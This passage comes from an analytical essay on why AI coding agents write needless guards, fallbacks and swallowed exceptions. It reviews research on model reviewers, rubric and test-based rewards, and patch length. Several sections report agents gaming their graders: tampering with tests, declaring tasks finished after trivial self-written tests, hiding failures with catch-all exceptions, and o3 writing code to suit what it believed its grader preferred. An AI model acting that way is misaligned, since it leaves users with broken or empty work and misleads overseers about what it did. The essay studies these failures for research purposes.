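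Many of those decisions may have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a language model classified the behavior checked by the stricter test as not required by the original bug report. If that is right, the reviewers often identified a possible omission and decided that the task didn't require it. That is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to demand every conceivable check.

The 27 rejections of correct patches fit the hypothesis better. Language models that classified the reviewers' claims found that in 15 of them, the reviewer demanded more than the bug report required. Such errors would teach an agent to add too much. But they were rare, and reviewers still did not penalize surplus code, because complexity alone was not a reason to fail a patch.

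On the tension between finding real faults and inventing them, Farrag cites the 2024 OpenAI paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese and colleagues, which found that longer critiques can contain more invented defects or dwell on trivial ones. However, a reviewer can catch more real faults without rejecting more correct code. In the Django experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30 wrong patches at high effort and 18 at low effort, but only two correct patches at each setting.

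### Does surplus code impress a model?

Some model reviewers may even reward surplus code. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took correct and incorrect Python programs and inserted functions that the programs never called. They then asked Gemini 2.0 Flash whether each program was correct:

| Unused functions added | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
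|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Adding eight useless functions made the programs nearly six times as long and raised this reviewer's acceptance rate by about 10 points for correct programs and 17 points for incorrect ones.

This bonus may not extend to ordinary defensive code. When Moon and colleagues added only one unused function and tested six models across five programming languages, the effect had no consistent direction. For example, GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct Python programs fell by 7 percentage points. A patch with one needless guard is closer to this case than to a program with eight extra functions.

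Other superficial features influenced the verdicts. When Moon and colleagues put a comment at the top claiming the code was correct, GPT-4o's acceptance of incorrect Python programs rose from about 37% to 49%. Random variable names also made Gemini more lenient if they had at least two characters. Such names would probably make the code harder for a person to read, so the effect can't come only from code looking more thorough. Asking the model to write test cases before judging reduced some of these effects but didn't remove them.

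Some evidence suggests that model judges don't always prefer longer answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) told the judge that one of two answers was "extended" and "highly detailed" and the other was concise, without changing the answers themselves. Qwen3-4B, a small model, became less likely to choose the answer labeled "extended". On code-generation tasks, its accuracy fell from 67.5% to 57.6% when that answer was right and rose from 75.4% to 80.2% when it was wrong. The model became more likely to choose an answer when it was called a "refined revision". But it might react differently to code that is actually long, rather than just described that way.

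*Judging the Judges* (2026) didn't focus on code, but it comes closer to separating a preference for longer answers from a penalty for omissions. It had five models judge answers against padded versions, and complete answers against shortened ones. Three preferred the padded versions, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the unpadded ones. When shortening had removed something of value, all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

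Every judge penalized missing checks, but at most one clearly penalized unnecessary ones. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, although the judges may have differed in their penalties because missing checks actually do more harm.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that model judges gave more weight than developers did to explanation and clarity in chat responses, but less weight to whether code was clear and unambiguous in edits to existing code. An agent trained on such judgments might learn to explain too much in conversation and write code that is harder to follow.

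### Revising until the reviewer approves

Teams can have an agent revise its patch until a model reviewer approves it. Suppose the patch is already correct and each review has a chance *f* of wrongly rejecting it. On average, the agent then makes f / (1 − f) needless revisions before it gets approval. Here is what that formula gives for some of the false-rejection rates above:

| Reviewer and task | False-rejection rate | Needless revisions per 100 correct patches | Revisions that add something the task didn't require |
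|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval, detailed prompt | 73.2% | 273 | 38 |
| Six newer models, short tasks, detailed prompt | 5.9% | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Django patches | 5.7% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 at medium effort, Django patches | 20% | 25 | 14 |

The last column assumes the agent adds whatever the reviewer asks for. For the short tasks, it uses Jin and Chen's finding that 14.1% of false rejections relied on an invented requirement, although the newer models may give different reasons. For Django, it uses the 15 of 27 rejections in which the reviewer demanded too much.

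Needless guards would tend to accumulate when a reviewer checks only whether the patch works, because that reviewer may request more guards but has no reason to request the removal of any. None of these experiments had an agent revise its work until the reviewer approved it, so this is an inference from separate findings.

The table also assumes that each review is independent of the previous one, which isn't realistic. When Farrag's reviewers judged 167 wrongly rejected programs a second time, they changed their verdict on only 28. An agent will therefore usually have to change something to get approval, but the reviewer may have no objections after that. Large patches also give reviewers more to object to than the short functions in most of these experiments. The true number of additions could therefore be higher or lower than in the table.

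Agents seem willing to change correct work when told it is wrong. Farrag cites a 2026 study by Mao and colleagues in which agents damaged verified work after being told it was faulty. Such changes can break code as well as clutter it. Of the 121 fixes that Farrag's reviewers proposed for programs that still counted as correct after the label corrections, 35 failed the tests or didn't run. People are more selective. In an open-source study that Farrag also cites, developers rejected most of an agent reviewer's comments.

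Code can also grow without a reviewer. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes an experiment called SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs. The code became wordier in most runs, and instructions about quality made it less wordy at the start but didn't slow the growth. A study of revision loops would therefore need a comparison group of agents that revise the same patches without a reviewer. Otherwise, researchers might attribute additions to the reviewer that the agent would have made anyway.

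Researchers could cheaply test whether model reviewers penalize missing checks more than needless ones. At the prices Shen and colleagues paid, the 700 reviews needed for the greeting-website experiment would cost about $66 with Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort, or $5 with Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort. Researchers could run the experiment once with a prompt that asks only whether the patch meets the requirement, and again with one that also asks whether anything in it is unnecessary. If the gap between the two penalties disappeared with the second prompt, teams could fix much of the problem by adding that question to their own review prompts.

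## Why rubrics give more credit for including than for leaving out

Model reviewers can also score a patch against a rubric of weighted criteria. *Presence criteria* give credit for including something, such as a test or a warning, while *absence criteria* give credit for avoiding something, such as an invented fact or an unnecessary check. In one widely used set of rubrics, presence criteria carry about ten times as much weight as absence criteria, so a model being scored can gain far more by adding material than by leaving it out.

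### From a checklist to a score

Developers usually have a language model write the criteria for each task and give each one a weight. Desirable features get positive weights and undesirable ones get negative weights. A grader, usually another model, then reads a response and records *g* = 1 for each criterion that describes it and *g* = 0 for each that doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this formula for the reward:

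R = (Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)) / Σ |w|

Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights and gives credit for each desirable feature the response has. Σ₋ sums over those with negative weights and gives credit for each undesirable feature the response avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps every score between 0 and 1. A developer can also replace the negatively weighted criterion "contains unnecessary code" with the positively weighted "contains no unnecessary code" without changing the score.

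Suppose an agent has to stop the greeting function from crashing on a blank nickname, and the rubric has nine presence criteria and one absence criterion, all with equal weight:

| Criterion | Weight | Short patch | Padded patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles a blank nickname | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Still greets other members by nickname | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Removes stray spaces | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Tests a blank nickname | +1 | Yes | Yes |
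| Tests an ordinary nickname | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the cause of the crash | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Handles a missing user | +1 | No | Yes |
| Logs a warning when the nickname is blank | +1 | No | Yes |
| Has a comment explaining each check | +1 | No | Yes |
| Contains unnecessary code | −1 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **7/10** | **9/10** |

The short patch is better for this website. The login code already rules out a missing user, blank nicknames are too ordinary to need a warning, and the comments repeat the code. But the padded patch gains three points for its additions and loses only one, so if an agent produced both kinds equally often, training would reinforce the padding.

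The absence criterion would need a weight above 3 to reverse the ranking. At a weight of 4, the short patch would score 10/13 (77%) and the padded one 9/13 (69%). Even then, a patch with fifty needless guards would lose the same 4 points as a patch with one, so each guard after the first would lose no more points and might satisfy another presence criterion.

### What training on such rubrics does

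Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model, to answer medical and science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. They trained the model twice on each subject, changing only the grader. They compared both graders with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that took no part in the training. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

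They also had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into categories. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. The table shows how fully the answers met each kind of criterion before and after training:

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| States or mentions particular facts | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
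| Has a particular style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Contains no factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids some other forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Disclaimers increased the most. A typical criterion gives credit for advising the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action. These disclaimers are the closest thing in the study to defensive elaboration, although some of the answers surely needed them.

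The two-point drop in absence criteria is small and comes entirely from the criteria that forbid particular content. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a remedy that rewards precision as well as coverage, found a similar split with the same starting model and medical rubrics. Ordinary rubric training raised satisfaction of presence criteria from 20.3% to 35.3% and lowered that of absence criteria from 40.4% to 37.2%.

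Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare answers from the original medical model and the one trained with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model higher for completeness (5.63 against 4.56) but lower for factual correctness (4.00 against 4.85), relevance (4.82 against 5.91) and especially conciseness (2.80 against 5.71). The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the original's.

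However, the judges without the rubric were told to rate conciseness and relevance separately, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they probably explain part of the reversal. People might also have rated the longer answers higher, since the human raters in early preference training often rewarded coverage.

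The strong grader reduced the drop in the trained model's overall rating but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation for the remaining decline is based on correlations. As training progressed, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (r = 0.53), while meeting absence criteria was unrelated to length. But they did not train the same model on rubrics with different shares of absence criteria, and they ran each training setup only once.

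A more controlled comparison comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, who kept the model and prompts the same and changed only the reward. Their rubrics consisted entirely of points to cover. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Factual claims per answer | Answers with no unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.459 | 16.0 | 21.4% |
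| Coverage only | 0.546 | 36.0 | 9.7% |
| No unsupported claims only | 0.334 | 11.7 | 41.2% |
| Half of each | 0.480 | 23.0 | 25.8% |

Rewarding coverage alone more than doubled the number of claims, which is good evidence that a reward made only of presence criteria makes answers longer. The evidence that individual claims became less reliable is weaker, because one unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer, and longer answers have more chances to fail. Some of the extra material was also welcome. On creative-writing prompts, the model trained for coverage beat a fixed competitor 37.6% of the time, up from 20.8% before training.

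Penalizing only unsupported claims had the opposite effect. The model said less and covered fewer of the required points.

### Why the list of things to avoid is so short

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics are unbalanced because people can list what an answer should contain but not all the ways it could go wrong. The same is true of code. A rubric for the greeting function can list the blank nickname, the only input that crashes the function. It can't list every needless check an agent might add, such as checks for a missing user, a nickname that is a number, or a database that returns two members at once. A general criterion such as "contains no unnecessary code" covers them all, but the grader has to look beyond the patch to apply it.

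Physicians also wrote mostly presence criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, so the imbalance isn't limited to rubrics written by models. But absence criteria carried 22.5% of the weight there, well over twice their share in RubricHub, so people can apparently list more faults than those models did.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether criteria about faults help train a model. Its model-written rubrics included such criteria, called "pitfalls", which made up 13.1% of the criteria in medicine and 14.5% in science. In a separate experiment on HealthBench, a model scored 37.2% whether or not its training rubrics included pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls were too vague or irrelevant, because anticipating a model's most common errors takes intuition and expertise. The test may also have missed a difference, since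 most of the HealthBench score depends on presence criteria too.

Some pitfalls have a negative weight but penalize omissions. In one example about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic, the pitfall penalizes an answer that recommends the full calculated dose without mentioning the risks of correcting the acidity too fast. Counting a rubric's negative criteria can therefore overstate how much it discourages unnecessary material.

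Developers can make each absence criterion count for more. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the answer and for all the positive criteria. Under that rule, the padded greeting patch would score 0 instead of 90%. The rule works only for faults listed in the rubric, and a good patch would also score 0 if the grader wrongly reported one.

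### Rubrics for agents' code

None of these training experiments involved coding agents, and absence criteria may work better for code than for medical advice. A patch shows which lines changed, so a grader can easily check a rule such as "does not modify the login code".

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore each project and write a rubric for the task. They told it to write four to eight criteria on whether the edits were minimal, local and sufficient, three to six on not cheating or making sweeping changes, and six to twelve on the requirements and the program's behavior. One example rubric, for a crash in the plotting library Matplotlib, has 22 criteria, and about eight of them forbid something, such as unnecessary imports or changes to unrelated classes. That is a much larger share than in the medical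 rubrics, although a single example can't show what is typical.

These rubrics did take points off for unnecessary edits, even in patches that passed the tests. But the criteria about edits were sometimes too strict. Patches that human developers had written and merged lost points for changing code in a different place than the rubric specified. An agent trained on such criteria might avoid edits that the task needs.

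The Matplotlib example also shows how a presence criterion can penalize a defensive guard. The program crashed because one function received an empty value instead of the object that draws the figure. An agent's patch returned a box of zero size whenever that object was missing or an error occurred. This stopped the crash and passed the tests, but it made the program ignore part of the figure when working out the layout. The rubric required the layout to stay correct, so the patch lost points for what the guard failed to do, whether or not anyone considered the guard unnecessary.

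Raghavendra and colleagues also examined patches that passed the tests but scored poorly on the rubric. GPT-5 judged 54% of the rubric's objections useful. The most common useful objections were that the patch had missed the underlying cause or an edge case. So even rubrics with many absence criteria were most useful for finding omissions. The researchers used the scores only to choose the best of 16 patches, so it is unknown whether training on such rubrics would make agents add less.

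### Credit for content that isn't there

In the greeting example, the grader judged every criterion correctly, but the padded response still scored higher because the rubric was badly designed. A grader can also misapply a good rubric by giving credit for something the response doesn't contain.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured such errors among criteria that the grader newly credited during training. With the weak grader, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects. The most common error was accepting a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

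In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) studied "vacuous credit", which a grader gives when the required content is missing altogether. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gives it credit for asking.

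To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had been judged correct in training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content a particular criterion required, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the intact response, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the generic statements instead, the two graders still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of such cases, respectively. Removing the required content therefore reduced credit, but surprisingly little.

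These errors can reverse what a model learns, because GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt. Suppose three responses score 0.6 and a fourth scores 0.7, including 0.2 for something it never said. The average is 0.625, so training reinforces the fourth response. Without the unearned credit it would score 0.5 against an average of 0.575, and training would discourage it.

Graders may also give undeserved credit when they see too much. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, worried that a grader shown the image in a visual question might work out the answer and credit a response that never gave it. They hid the image from the grader, and their tests showed that limiting what the grader saw reduced undeserved credit.

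Unearned credit, given for content a response lacks, is evidence against the hypothesis that graders punish omissions too heavily. In the deletion test, the two graders noticed the missing content only about 18% and 30% of the time, so most omissions would have gone unpenalized. But the responses that received this credit often contained empty assurances, generic safety advice or defensive qualifications. A model trained on these grades could learn to replace the specific thing a user needs with a general caution, which is both an omission error and an addition error.

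## Why tests punish missing code and ignore surplus code

Tests usually can't detect surplus code, whereas rubrics can at least mention it, though they may give it too little weight. A test runs the program and compares its behavior with the expected behavior, so extra code doesn't affect the score if it leaves that behavior unchanged.

### Two kinds of test

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a common way to grade coding tasks. The agent receives a real project and a request for a change, and two sets of tests grade the result. *Fail-to-pass* tests cover the requested behavior, so they fail on the original code and should pass once the agent has finished. *Pass-to-pass* tests cover what already worked and should pass both before and after. The agent never sees the fail-to-pass tests.

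If the task is to stop the greeting function from crashing on blank nicknames, a fail-to-pass test might check that a member without a nickname sees "Hello". A pass-to-pass test might check that Ana still sees "Hello, Ana". Version 1 of the function, which lacks the nickname check, fails the first test. Version 2 passes both with or without its needless guard against a missing user.

Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, gave a reward only if every test passed. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen gave partial credit:

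R = share of fail-to-pass tests passed, if every pass-to-pass test passes; otherwise R = 0

In one of their examples, an agent had to meet 20 requirements in a project that used the web framework FastAPI. It built nearly everything, but it put two functions in the wrong place and passed 121 of 137 target tests. This attempt would score 0.88 under the partial-credit formula and zero under the all-or-nothing rule.

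Neither formula includes patch length or the amount of unnecessary code, although developers can add a penalty for edit size. Surplus code lowers the reward only if it breaks something a test covers, as a guard that rejects valid input might. A test can also catch the needless guard in the greeting function by requiring an error when the function receives no user. But the test's author would have to anticipate that guard, which is the same problem rubric writers face.

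Pass-to-pass tests also discourage agents from cleaning up. An agent that wrongly deletes an old check can lose the whole reward, while one that leaves an obsolete check in place loses nothing.

### What a guard earns in a group of eight

Training compares attempts at the same task, so a guard's effect depends on how attempts with it do against attempts without it. Take eight attempts under the all-or-nothing rule, four of which include an extra guard. Five of the eight pass, so the average reward is 0.625. Subtracting this average leaves +0.375 for each pass and −0.625 for each failure:

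| | Attempts | Passes | Average reward | Average after subtracting 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the guard | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.125 |
| Without the guard | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.125 |

Training therefore makes the guard more likely. Mehta and Chen subtract the group average in this way. Mehta and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation, which changes the size of these numbers but not their sign.

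A difference of one pass could easily be luck, but over many groups the luck averages out and leaves the guard's real effect on the pass rate. Let *h* be the share of attempts in which the guard turns a failure into a pass, and *b* the share in which it turns a pass into a failure. If half of all attempts include the guard, those attempts average (h − b)/2 above the group mean.

A guard that never changes the result has h = b = 0, so it gets no push in either direction. Suppose a group has eight attempts, four with the guard and four without, and three of each four pass. The group average is 0.75, and after subtracting it, each half averages zero. Tests therefore reward surplus code only if it sometimes helps, but even rare help is enough. A guard that rescues one attempt in a hundred and never breaks anything still gets a slight positive push, and the reward has no penalty to offset it.

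This is the case from the first section in which the grader never notices needless checks and the threshold for adding one falls to zero. Here, though, *p* is the chance that a hidden test requires the check, which may differ greatly from the chance that a user needs it.

Training can still reinforce a useless guard, because it credits everything in a successful attempt. Mehta and colleagues point out that when an agent's own testing leads to a fix, the testing gets credit along with the fix. Guards could get the same credit without having helped, if careful attempts tend to contain both more guards and fewer bugs. If agents add more guards when they are struggling, training would discourage guards instead.

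The ParanoiaEval results show no such bonus, since runs with a needless precaution passed the tests slightly less often than average. Training on those tasks would not encourage agents to add the precautions. But the agents passed so often that precautions had few failures to prevent, and there would be more to prevent on harder tasks.

Easy tasks also do little to remove a habit that an agent already has. If an agent passes 95% of the time, all eight attempts will pass in about 66% of groups. Every attempt in those groups gets the average score, so the groups have no effect on training, however cluttered the code is.

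### Fallbacks and swallowed exceptions

Extra code has the best chance of helping when the agent's other code is faulty. When a Python program hits an error, it raises an *exception*, which stops the program unless some other code catches it. Code *swallows* an exception if it catches the error and carries on without reporting it. A *fallback* is a simpler substitute that runs when the main code fails. This version of the greeting function does both:

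```python
def greeting(user):
    try:
        return "Hello, " + user.nickname.strip()
    except Exception:
        return "Hello"
```

It passes both of the tests above. It would also pass hidden tests with a missing user or a nickname that is a number, as long as the expected answer was "Hello". An agent that can't see the tests can therefore cover many cases at once without working out which can happen. But if somebody later renames the nickname field in the database, every member will see a plain "Hello" and no error will appear.

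Swallowing an exception can also make a failing test pass. Suppose the greeting sits at the top of a page, and a test checks only whether the member's messages appear below it. If the agent misspells `nickname`, the page crashes and the test fails. With the catch-all version, the page loads without the member's name and the test passes, so the agent gets the same reward as if it had spelled the word correctly.

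*Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar example. A function reads a number from a database and returns 0 if the query fails. According to the post, returning 0 makes the code more likely to pass integration tests, which run several parts of a program together. But the rest of the program can't distinguish a real 0 from a lost connection, which could be disastrous if the number is a price in a shop.

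In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes asking an agent to group the pages of a wiki by topic. The natural choice is the Louvain method, an algorithm that finds clusters, but agents usually add a cruder method in case it fails, such as grouping pages alphabetically. Goedecke finds this most harmful in prototypes, because a developer testing an idea rarely reads every line and may measure the fallback instead of the idea.

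It isn't clear how often error handling saves an attempt from failing. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five agents and found that tests missed error-handling code most consistently, with miss rates up to 86% in Java and 81% in Python. Handlers that no test reaches can't affect the reward. However, these were finished pull requests, and an attempt during training is more likely to contain a bug that triggers a handler.

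A model can also write code that runs reliably with very little error handling. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) tested three small, older models by having them write scripts for 150 construction-safety prompts. GPT-4o-mini's scripts ran successfully most often, but only 3.3% of them included error handling, compared with 21.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether more error handling would have helped any of them.

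### What practitioners suspect

Several programmers have blamed reinforcement learning for these habits. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) wrote that models were "mortally terrified of exceptions" and that he didn't know what the labs were doing to them in training. He also posted an absurdly cautious division function as satire. Goedecke's "best guess" is that code with fallbacks succeeds more often in training. Boris the Brave thinks that agents are rewarded when their code works and aren't penalized for its length or poor quality. The LessWrong post gives much the same account.

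These are informed conjectures. The four writers describe a habit they have seen in their own work, and Goedecke has seen it in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, which come from three different companies. Their reports are decent evidence that the habit is widespread, but not of how much of agents' code is unneeded. They are much weaker evidence about the cause, because none of the writers reports a training experiment. Their agreement about the cause adds little, since the explanation was already circulating. Goedecke links to an online discussion in which Cursor users had also blamed reinforcement learning.

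In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) blames human feedback instead, on the theory that raters dislike a crash more than a wrong or degraded result. A program that looks for concealed failures, such as swallowed exceptions, reported 0.435 serious findings per file in 955 files attributed to AI and 0.242 in 955 human files. This association between authorship and style would look the same whether the cause was human ratings, tests or imitation of cautious code.

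Karpathy's later remarks suggest another explanation. In an interview quoted in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, he complained that models kept adding try-catch statements and treating his project as production software, when his code could safely rely on certain assumptions. An agent that misjudges the project this way overestimates *p* and would add needless checks even under a fair reward.

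The timing only loosely fits the reinforcement-learning explanation. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) found that small code models used try-catch in about 3% of snippets, the same rate as the reference code. Their main fault was too little protection. Of the compiled code from the smallest Qwen model, 45.8% was less robust than the reference. Complaints about excessive caution became prominent later that year, but by then programmers were using larger models that worked on whole projects, so reinforcement learning wasn't the only change.

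### Models before and after training

Comparing a model before and after test-based training is a better way to find the cause. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI trained the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks that the company had built. Before this training, the model's failures on the DeepSWE benchmark were typically omissions. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the target tests, and the failed attempts the researchers read usually missed one or two requirements. On tasks that only the trained model solved, it implemented the whole specification.

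So the training seems to have reduced omissions, as expected from the reward, but the study didn't count needless additions. The trained model took fewer steps, with the median on DeepSWE falling from 150 to 98, so it wasn't simply doing more of everything. But an agent can write a longer patch in fewer steps.

Mehta and Chen found that a different model began to check its work more. The share of attempts in which it created its own test or scratch file rose from 14.3% to 32.6% on one benchmark. In one case, it wrote a temporary test, which revealed that its code was looking up the wrong name. It fixed the mistake and deleted the test, so the extra check left no clutter in the patch. *CodeMidas* (2026) compared early and late training attempts and found that the agent increasingly drafted code in its reasoning before editing files. This also doesn't show whether the code contained more guards.

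One result suggests that further training doesn't always make patches longer. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), a model's patches on 731 coding tasks shrank from an average of 415.5 added lines to 111.7, while it edited slightly more of the files that the reference solutions changed. A few enormous patches can heavily affect an average like this. The model also trained on office tasks instead of coding tests, so the result doesn't show how training on coding tests affects patch length.

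The closest experiment to this question concerns what models believe about their graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of four versions of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. The versions came from successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Some copies read that the grader preferred code that catches errors and returns a fallback, while users preferred code that stops immediately on an error. Other copies read the opposite. The researchers repeated this with two other style choices, and with authorities other than users.

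Later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly than earlier ones, averaged over the three style choices and 14 coding evaluations. This suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model's coding style depend more on what it thinks the grader wants, but it doesn't show that real graders had taught o3 to write needless fallbacks. The researchers also recorded how often each version caught errors before reading any of the documents. Those rates can't separate needless error handling from useful handling, because the researchers had deliberately chosen style questions with no right answer.

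None of these studies counts unnecessary guards before and after training on coding tests. Anyone with both versions of a model could count them by running both on the paired ParanoiaEval tasks. If this training causes the habit, the trained model should add more precautions than the earlier version to the tasks that don't need them.

### Missing work that no test covers

Tests ignore missing code as well, if it affects only behavior that they don't cover:

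| | A test covers the behavior | No test covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Something needed is missing | Loses some or all of the reward | No effect |
| Something needless is present | Loses reward if it breaks the behavior, gains if it hides a failure | No effect |

An agent could therefore leave out an error message that users need while writing five guards around a function that tests are likely to cover.

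In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that do too little for this reason. While training large coding agents, Fu saw them reason about which tests the evaluation would probably run, write a couple of easy tests of their own, and declare the task finished as soon as those passed. In an example Fu takes from Google DeepMind, an agent writes a correct test that an empty list should produce an empty list, then writes a useless function that always returns an empty list.

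Fu distinguishes this from *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a loophole, for instance by editing the tests. *LEGO-RL* (2026) recorded that kind of tampering at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% before blocking it by hiding the tests until grading and undoing any edits to them. Early stopping is harder to block because the agent breaks no rule.

The group arithmetic suggests how training could encourage skipping an untested requirement, even though skipping it earns nothing by itself. Trying to meet the requirement means changing more code. If those changes break a tested behavior 2% of the time, attempts that skip the requirement will pass up to two percentage points more often, and training would then favor skipping it. Adding needless guards carries the same risk, which is why *b* appears in the formula.

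More thorough tests should reduce early stopping, and the Kimi results fit this. The training tasks specified many separate requirements, each with at least one hidden check, and on newly solved tasks the trained model no longer declared success too soon. However, Fu reports that early stopping tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable.

Some agents stop early for simpler reasons. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), Gemma-4-E4B, a small model used to repair security flaws, stopped after a median of 16 steps. It produced a wrong patch in 60% of its runs and no patch in 32%. The researchers then changed the software around the model to make it check its patch before finishing. Runs without a patch fell to 7%, and 41% of runs ended with a correct one. This supports the remedy more than Fu's explanation, because a weak model may stop early without predicting how it will be graded.

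If models do act on guesses about their graders, as the o3 experiment suggests, they could write too much code or too little. An agent might catch every exception because it expects hidden tests of unusual inputs, or stop once the main feature runs because it expects only a quick check of that feature. Its choice would depend on the tests it imagines, even when the project's own files show which checks the program needs.

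## How much unnecessary work agents produce

An agent's patch is usually longer than the fix a developer wrote for the same problem. Some of the extra code may be useful, such as tests, and even a short patch may contain an unnecessary check. To find out how much of an agent's work is unnecessary, someone has to remove parts of it and see whether anything breaks.

### Longer than the developer's fix

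Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, compared patches from 28 repair systems with developers' fixes on SWE-bench Verified. They included only patches that passed the tests and counted every added or deleted line. The median system changed 121.78% more lines than the developers did, or about 2.2 times as many. A standard measure of code branching was also 44% higher.

All 28 systems exceeded the developers, by between 18% and more than 15,000%. The four largest figures came from the systems that most often left tests or reproduction scripts (throwaway programs that trigger the bug) in their patches. The systems are all old, since they come from the benchmark's November 2025 leaderboard.

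In their position paper on coding agents, Wang and colleagues removed this kind of clutter before measuring. They dropped new files, test changes and anything that wasn't Python. Even so, for every model, more than 15% of successful patches were over one and a half times as long as the developer's. Two language models then judged why the longer patches were longer, and could give several reasons for each:

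| Reason | Share of longer patches |
|---|---|
| Wordy code | about 60% |
| Changes beyond the request | 50–65% |
| Overly defensive code | 20–30% |
| Too much documentation | 20–30% |
| Over-engineering | about 10% |

Defensive code was common, but much less so than wordy code. The judges' instructions may have inflated the count of defensive code. They described the developer's patch as the minimal, optimal solution and defined defensive code as checks or error handling that this patch didn't have, so a check the developer had forgotten would count as overly defensive.

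Developers' patches aren't minimal. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 128 Java issues that didn't primarily ask for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). Developers refactored something anyway in 36.72% of their patches, while older agents did so in only 21.43% of theirs. Individual agents can still go much further than a sensible developer would. One agent, asked to remove three lines of unused code, changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. Another was asked to raise a time limit in a test, and its patch grew so much that the developers told it "defensive coding is not required in test code".

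Wang and colleagues also looked for omissions. About 20% of successful patches lacked some functionality that the developer's patch had, while just over 10% contained unrelated changes. The comparison probably understates additions, because the judges counted only differences in what the program does and so would have missed a guard that never runs. It may also overstate omissions, because the researchers had removed new files, which could have contained some of the missing functionality. Still, a patch can clearly be both too long and incomplete, as the gaps in test-based rewards would suggest.

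### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) studied *over-editing*, which means changing more of the existing code than the task requires. They took 400 short, working Python functions and broke each in one or two places, for instance by replacing < with <=, so that they would know how small a fix could be. Undoing the damage never touches more than two lines, so a much larger fix is probably over-editing.

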